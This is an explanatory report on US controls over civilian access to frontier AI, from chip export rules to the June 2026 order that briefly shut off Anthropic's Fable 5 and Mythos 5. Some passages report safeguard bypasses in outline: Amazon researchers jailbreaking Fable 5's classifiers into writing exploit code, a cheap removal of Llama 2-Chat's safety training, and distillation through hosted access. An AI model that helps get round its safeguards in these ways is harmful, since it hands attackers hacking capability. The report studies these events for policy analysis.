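# Forecasting government controls on civilian access to frontier AI

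## What does it mean for a government to control access to frontier AI?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, not to let any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a government licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer, and the public went without Fable 5 for 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and file transfers.

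A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Civilian access means use by people and organisations outside government. A government controls that access when it decides, by law, order or request, which civilians may use such a model and on what terms. It can intervene at several stages, from the manufacture of chips to the use of the finished model.

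### From chips to users

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. During training, they feed examples of text, images or sound through a network of linked processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the links when the model makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that wants to stop a rival from making such a model targets the chips because they are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a developer needs a great many of them.

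Training produces a set of numbers, the strengths of the links within the model, called its weights. The weights are expensive to create but easy to move, because they are only a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, in any country and on any terms.

Most people use AI models through hosted access, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software call the model. The developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or shut down the whole service. A government can therefore control access by giving orders to a single company, which can comply within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order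 arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the shutdown the same day.

Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, which is a large part of why researchers and poorer countries value these releases. Removing the safety training is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined user can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

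Some capability also leaks through hosted access. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, and ordinary access is enough to collect those answers. A government worried about a rival's AI industry therefore has a reason to care who uses hosted models.

A government can withdraw access to a hosted model and restore it two weeks later. With open weights, its one good chance to control access is before publication, because afterwards it can punish people who share the file but cannot end access. Controls on hosted models will therefore probably come and go, while controls on open weights, if governments adopt them, will probably come early and rest on less evidence. The US government has so far held back from restricting open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information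 Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to build the means to monitor them.

### Licences, letters and sanctions

US controls on AI rest mostly on export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, decides what needs a licence. According to the National Law Review, an export licence is official permission to export, re-export or transfer a restricted item. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

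Under US law, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS calls it a deemed export, and it legally counts as a shipment to that person's home country. For example, if a chip designer in California shows restricted blueprints to a colleague from India who is there on a work visa, the law treats the blueprints as exported to India. *Deemed exports*, BIS's public guidance page, exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents (green-card holders).

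The Commerce Department has treated access to a hosted AI model as an export, but lawyers dispute whether the rules extend that far. Fable 5 users get answers without ever seeing the weights, architecture or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that the rules are hard to apply because officials designed them for separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is a service that people can use at any time from anywhere.

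It used an is-informed letter, which BIS (2024) describes in guidance to industry as a notice to a single company or university that it now needs a licence for particular transactions, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The letter binds only its recipient. Ignoring it carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaking a published rule, unlike ignoring one of BIS's milder letters, such as those that flag a suspicious customer and leave the company to investigate. BIS can send an is-informed letter quickly and in confidence, without publishing a rule first. The letter may also preview a general rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022 shortly before it issued its general chip rule that October.

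Sanctions restrict dealings with a particular person, company or country, whatever the item, whereas export controls restrict where a particular item may go. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), in the US Treasury, runs most American sanctions. Because sanctions cover transactions in general, OFAC can restrict services more easily than BIS can, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. However, Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and that OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

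### Six levels of control

A six-level scale, running from the inputs of AI to its users, lets readers compare controls.

1. Hardware. The state restricts the sale of advanced chips or of the machines that make them. The United States has done this to China since October 2022.

2. Remote computing and weights. The state restricts the renting of chips over the internet, or the transfer of a model's weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply computing, above a set amount, to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

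3. Requested review or staged release. The government asks a developer to show it a model before release, or to begin with a small group of users. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to such a request and limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported.

4. A binding order on a named model. The 12 June letter to Anthropic is the example.

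5. A general rule or statute that licenses access. Every model that meets some published test needs permission, whoever made it. The United States has no such rule. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would create a power of this sort.

6. Exclusion of ordinary citizens from a class of models. A hypothetical case: Congress reserves all models above a certain hacking ability for vetted hospitals, utilities and defence firms, and everybody else makes do with weaker ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes an arrangement along these lines, with frontier models for vetted organisations and lower tiers for the public.

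Level 6 means that a government deliberately shuts the public out as a standing policy. Ordinary Americans' loss of access to Fable 5 in June 2026 doesn't qualify, because it was a side effect of an order about foreigners and lasted less than three weeks.

The line between levels 3 and 5 is harder to draw. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for any "covered frontier model", meaning one that the National Security Agency judges to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, the organisations that get a model ahead of its general release. The order says that the scheme does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Yet CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier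 AI models* (2026) cited two people who said that officials had begun to choose which companies got the newest models, while a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose terms the administration had still not published.

A workable way to classify a control is by what happens to a developer that refuses to comply. If the developer faces legal penalties, the control belongs at level 4 or 5. If it risks only official displeasure, the control stays at level 3, even though a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic on 12 June may not feel free to refuse a request on 26 June.

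Governments do not have to take the levels in order, and they can use several at once. When Commerce reached level 4, it was not enforcing any control on model weights. The Biden administration had issued one in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed that control only in November 2026, five months after the government first used level 4, and the same rule tightened another level 2 control, on remote computing. Commerce also lifted its order to Anthropic in stages. It loosened the order on 26 June and dropped it four days later, when Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The chip controls stayed in place throughout.

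### Who, how firmly and for how long

A control's level alone is not enough information for a forecast. Two controls at level 4 can differ as much as a travel warning and a closed border, and three other facts account for most of the difference.

The first thing to record about a control is who loses access, both on paper and in practice. The June order formally applied to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because of how Anthropic's service worked. The group can also change while the control remains in force. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from the 26 June letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the same order, a hospital on that list could get access while a hospital off it could not.

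How binding a control is matters because it predicts compliance and shows how much litigation and conflict with industry a government is willing to face. Lutnick's June letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, accepted limits on GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request and said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to become the default.

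The harm a control does, and how users should respond, depend on how long it lasts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days during which the two Anthropic models were unavailable. A company can get through an interruption of that length by using a second supplier. The chip controls have lasted more than four years and tightened over time, and China has had to plan an industry around them.

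| Control | Level | Who loses access | How binding | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | 1 | Buyers in China | Published rules with penalties | Since October 2022 |
| January 2025 control on weights | 2 | Countries outside a group of 18 close allies, to varying degrees | Published rule, never enforced | Shelved after four months, deleted after 22 |
| November 2026 rule on remote computing | 2 | Companies based in China, Macau and places under a US arms embargo | Published rule with penalties | Open-ended |
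| Limits on GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | Everyone without government approval | Request | Weeks, by OpenAI's expectation |
| 12 June 2026 letter to Anthropic | 4 | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice | Order with penalties | 18 days |

Of these five cases, the control closest to the public lasted the shortest time, and the one furthest from the public has lasted the longest. Five cases from one country prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that a higher level of control is deeper or more permanent.

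The government has already restricted access to frontier AI, so whether it will do so is no longer a useful thing to forecast. Three questions remain: which level of control comes next, including whom it excludes and how binding it is; by what date it arrives, since almost any control becomes likely over a long enough period; and how long it lasts. The probability of a lasting order is the probability that one is issued multiplied by the probability that it then stays in force, and a forecaster could reasonably put the first high and the second low.

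## How did controls on chips spread to remote computing and model weights?

The US controls on AI chips began in August 2022 with letters to two companies. By November 2026 they had expanded to cover who may rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil. In that time the government also introduced controls on model weights, but shelved them before anyone had to comply. Twice, the government let Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sell products to China that the government had previously blocked.

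### Two letters and a general rule

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for any future export of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's securities filing, which describes the requirement as "effective immediately". The government also restricted Nvidia's rival AMD. McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) says the legal ground was the risk that the chips would reach a foreign military, and notes that BIS rarely imposed licence requirements by letter at the time.

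The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that applied to every company 42 days later, on 7 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for making them. It also covers other goods if they are meant for a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory. BIS phased the rule in over two weeks, and the limits on the chips themselves took effect last, on 21 October.

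The rule also extended American jurisdiction over goods made abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, US export law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used American tools or software. Almost every advanced chip meets that test, so the US can require a licence for shipping a chip between two foreign countries, even if the chip never enters the United States.

### Closing the ways round, 2023 and 2024

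Nvidia responded by designing slower versions of its chips for the Chinese market, and BIS changed the limits to cover them. Its rules of 17 October 2023 also extended the licence requirement for chip-making equipment from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Another provision, which took effect that November, tied the licence requirement to the location of the buyer's headquarters, so a Chinese company needed a licence to receive restricted chips at a subsidiary anywhere in the world.

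In autumn 2024 BIS loosened the rules slightly by offering to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that their suppliers would not need a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, in return, a data centre might have to admit US inspectors, and BIS could bar it from supplying computing power "above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern". So the government was already limiting who could rent the chips, but only as a condition of a permit the data centre had requested.

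BIS resumed tightening its controls on 2 December 2024. It added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, covering chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that cannot receive US goods without a licence (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

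### Model weights, January to May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, was much broader. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it created the first export control on model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best models and to large clusters of chips. Controlling weights follows from controlling chips, because if the United States denies a rival the hardware to train a model, the rival's next best option is to get a copy of a finished one.

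The control was narrow, applying only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time, and exempting open-weight models. The developers it covered already had strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. It also did not restrict hosted access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule covered weights and did not address whether a model itself counts as controlled technology.

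A companion rule, published on 16 January, requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the customer comes through an approved route. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips abroad by describing them as something harmless.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster attributes this decision to protests from industry and US allies. The replacement took 18 months and did not include the control on model weights.

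### The H20 and the H200

While dropping the Diffusion Rule, the new administration also changed its mind about which chips China could buy. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the company disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the chip, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the administration agreed to take 15% of the revenue from these sales.

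In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, and BIS wrote this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The agency would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also list remote users that are located in China, Russia or six other countries, or are owned by companies based there (Bureau of Industry and Security). As in 2024, the government loosened control over the hardware in exchange for information about its remote users.

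### Why renting escaped the rules

Export law was written for things that move from one country to another. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and repeated the advice in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that until November 2026 US export controls did not stop a data centre from giving customers remote access to chips that it could not have shipped to their country.

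Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model on 1,000 H100 chips. From October 2022 it needed a licence to import them, and from November 2023 it also needed one to install them in its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to the Shanghai company, which could then train the same model. Because the chips would never have a Chinese owner, none of the earlier rules would clearly apply. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

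BIS now disputes part of this history. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's new assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". The Diffusion Rule had also moved the headquarters test to a different part of the regulations, and there was confusion over whether the test had survived the rule's end. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that it had. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* reports that data centres that had received chips without the required licence could keep using them until further notice.

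### The November 2026 rule

The rule on remote computing requires a licence for chips sold anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will supply "significant" computing to companies based in China or another embargoed place. The requirement also applies if a data centre buys chips for a permitted purpose and later starts serving such customers. The rule does not treat renting out computing as an export.

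"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of nearly 16,000, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The Malaysian company in the example would need a licence to rent out 1,000 chips but could rent out 700 without one. Linked data centres that work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer across several buildings. Developers use far more chips than the limit allows to train a leading model.

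Existing arrangements are harder to regulate because the chips have already been sold. Data centre operators that already supply this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". The threat works only on operators that want to buy more American chips, but nearly all operators of large data centres do.

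The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer's parent company is American. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The published rule gives no country-by-country evidence (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026).

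According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote access rule. BIS's own agenda may therefore be a poor guide to the next rule. The usual procedure also gives little warning. All six published rules that tightened the chip controls between 2022 and 2026 were interim final rules, which an agency can issue without publishing a draft for comment. Only the Diffusion Rule gave companies months to prepare, and the government dropped it two days before they had to comply.

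### A fixed number ages

The United States has used computing thresholds before, and they soon became outdated. In the 1990s it restricted exports of powerful computers according to how many million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) they could perform. From 1996, a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia could get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Ordinary business computers kept getting faster, so a limit meant for supercomputers began to cover common office equipment. Buyers could also link cheap machines together to match a restricted one. The government raised the threshold five times between 1999 and 2002, when it reached 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1996 figure.

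The 12 million TPP limit has the same weakness. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach it, so the rule will tighten every year unless BIS raises the number. The Diffusion Rule's limit of 10^26 operations would also have caught more models each year. However, BIS lowered its chip limits in 2023 to catch weaker products, and made its first large concession only in January 2026, for a chip that Nvidia had announced more than two years before. In the 1990s, the main pressure to raise the supercomputer limits came from American companies that wanted to sell ordinary goods. Today's chips are still far from ordinary, and the government wants to preserve a lead over China, so its thresholds will probably rise more slowly than the old ones did.

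### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule regulates rental indirectly, through the sale of chips, but the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate it directly. The Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's powers, by adding "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where the Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require the Malaysian company to get a licence for its Chinese customer, no matter when the company had bought its chips or whether it wanted more.

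The bill's text is broader than the case its supporters made for it. In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, said that it concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text refers to any "foreign person" and lists no countries. Baker McKenzie notes that it would cover goods, software and technology, not only chips. A future administration could use it to control foreigners' access to a hosted AI model if the model counted as a controlled item. Commerce claimed that power in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects a judgment in Congress that BIS would need new authority to control such access.

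The bill has broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Both bills then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the House bill was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed without a Senate vote.

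The Remote Access Security Act's best remaining chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill. In early December 2026 Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass export-control measures in that bill, including one of McCormick's, according to ProKerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). If the act does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The November rule has probably made the act less urgent, because the rule already covers the largest rentals. The Cloud Security Act, a weaker alternative that two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

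### The pace so far

The table lists 13 changes to the chip controls and their offshoots. It leaves out technical corrections, decisions on single licences, additions to the Entity List and the June 2026 order about Anthropic's models. A stricter or looser definition of a change would alter the counts.

| Date | Change | Direction | Days since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Aug 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD | Tighter | – |
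| 7 Oct 2022 | General rule on chips and chip-making | Tighter | 42 |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Lower chip limits, headquarters test | Tighter | 375 |
| About 1 Oct 2024 | Advance approval for data centres | Looser | 350 |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Memory and more equipment | Tighter | 62 |
| 13 Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, including weights | Tighter | 42 |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Checks by chip factories | Tighter | 3 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | 83 |
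| 13 May 2025 | Diffusion Rule shelved | Looser | 34 |
| 14 Jul 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | 62 |
| 15 Jan 2026 | H200 sales allowed on conditions | Looser | 185 |
| 31 May 2026 | Headquarters test reaffirmed | Tighter | 136 |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Remote computing and five countries | Tighter, though it deleted the weights control | 172 |

Nine of the 13 changes tightened the controls and four loosened them. The changes came about 130 days apart on average, but about every three months since October 2024. The direction of one change is a weak predictor of the next, because consecutive changes went the same way eight times out of 12, compared with the six or seven expected if the order were random.

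Controls took much longer to spread beyond hardware to model weights and remote computing. The first control on weights came 29 months after the letters to Nvidia and AMD, and it never took practical effect. The general rule on remote computing took 51 months, even though the gap had been visible since BIS's 2009 advice and the House had voted to close it in 2024.

Is-informed letters led to a general rule in only one of three well-known cases. The first letters were followed by a general rule 42 days later. The government reversed course on the April 2025 letter about the H20 after about three months. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and no general rule on access to models had followed by early December. BIS sends many of these letters in confidence, so nobody outside the government can say how often the rest lead to rules.

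## Why did the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026, and on what authority?

The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a day after Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two export-control provisions that nobody had applied to a running AI model before. He withdrew the order before a court could rule on it. The government made its case through unnamed officials and social media posts, and published no technical evidence at the time.

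### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use the model to repair their own systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

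Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and heard no objection. But the two sides were already at odds over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

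Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way to bypass its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of every frontier model, including models from other companies. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably wasn't trying to harm the company. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

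The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not describe the threat. Anthropic did not comply. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

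Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order covered foreigners living in the United States, and any mistake risked criminal penalties. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

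### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build.

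The eventual fix was more modest: a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the product slightly less useful to the public.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for users on an approved list. He wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for these partners, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the more dangerous version of the model returned first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

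Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange Anthropic promised to hunt for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models and to tell officials about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

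- When a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to it and to its safeguards.
- The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and share its new defences for testing.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

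These are promises rather than licence conditions, because no licence requirement remained. They still changed how Anthropic operates. On the day the controls ended, the company said it was coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. In practice, a negotiated arrangement (level 3) replaced the binding order on a named model (level 4), and the government kept a say in who could use the more capable version.

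### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

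Lutnick's letter gave a different reason. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards cannot explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The dispute over the Glasswing list explains it better. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says that officials never raised this.

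Anthropic responded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When the company reran Amazon's tests, three weaker models found the same software flaws: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system normally ask.

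Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and badly wanted its product back, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check them, and the government has offered no competing results. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of whether this bypass made anyone more dangerous.

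The government had a better argument than the one it made. Fable 5 had Mythos-level skills behind its safeguards, outsiders had bypassed part of those safeguards within days, and Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. A government that waits for a serious jailbreak may act too late, because it cannot take back a capability that has spread. Tech Policy Press describes this as a choice between controlling a model for what it adds to existing tools and controlling it for what it can do, regardless of those tools.

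The second standard would apply to much more than one company. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that a government that took the June order at face value could not permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. An administration official told Axios that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

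### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The letter rested on a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b).

The statute, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The next paragraph of the statute calls for consultation between agencies and public notice, and on 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had complied. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same test. Kessler's testimony a month later answered only part of this. He said that, unlike licence decisions, is-informed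 letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of letters in general, but it does not settle whether a letter can replace the process Congress set out for this power.

The regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gives this concern a factual basis. But Lutnick used the rule to require a licence for every foreigner, so a Canadian programmer faced the same restriction as a Russian military hacker. Mayer Brown calls this reach "without precedent".

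Both provisions also need a controlled item. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not name the other item. Rozenshtein considers three candidates:

- **The weights.** They fit the definition best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. A control on weights alone would have hit the company's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix the problem, and left the public untouched.
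- **Particular answers.** Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch them.
- **Access itself.** This matches what the order did, and has the least support in existing law.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When a user abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's computers and only the answer crosses the border. Nothing crosses a border if the user is a foreigner in California, and the Commerce Department has to show that Anthropic "released" technology to that person.

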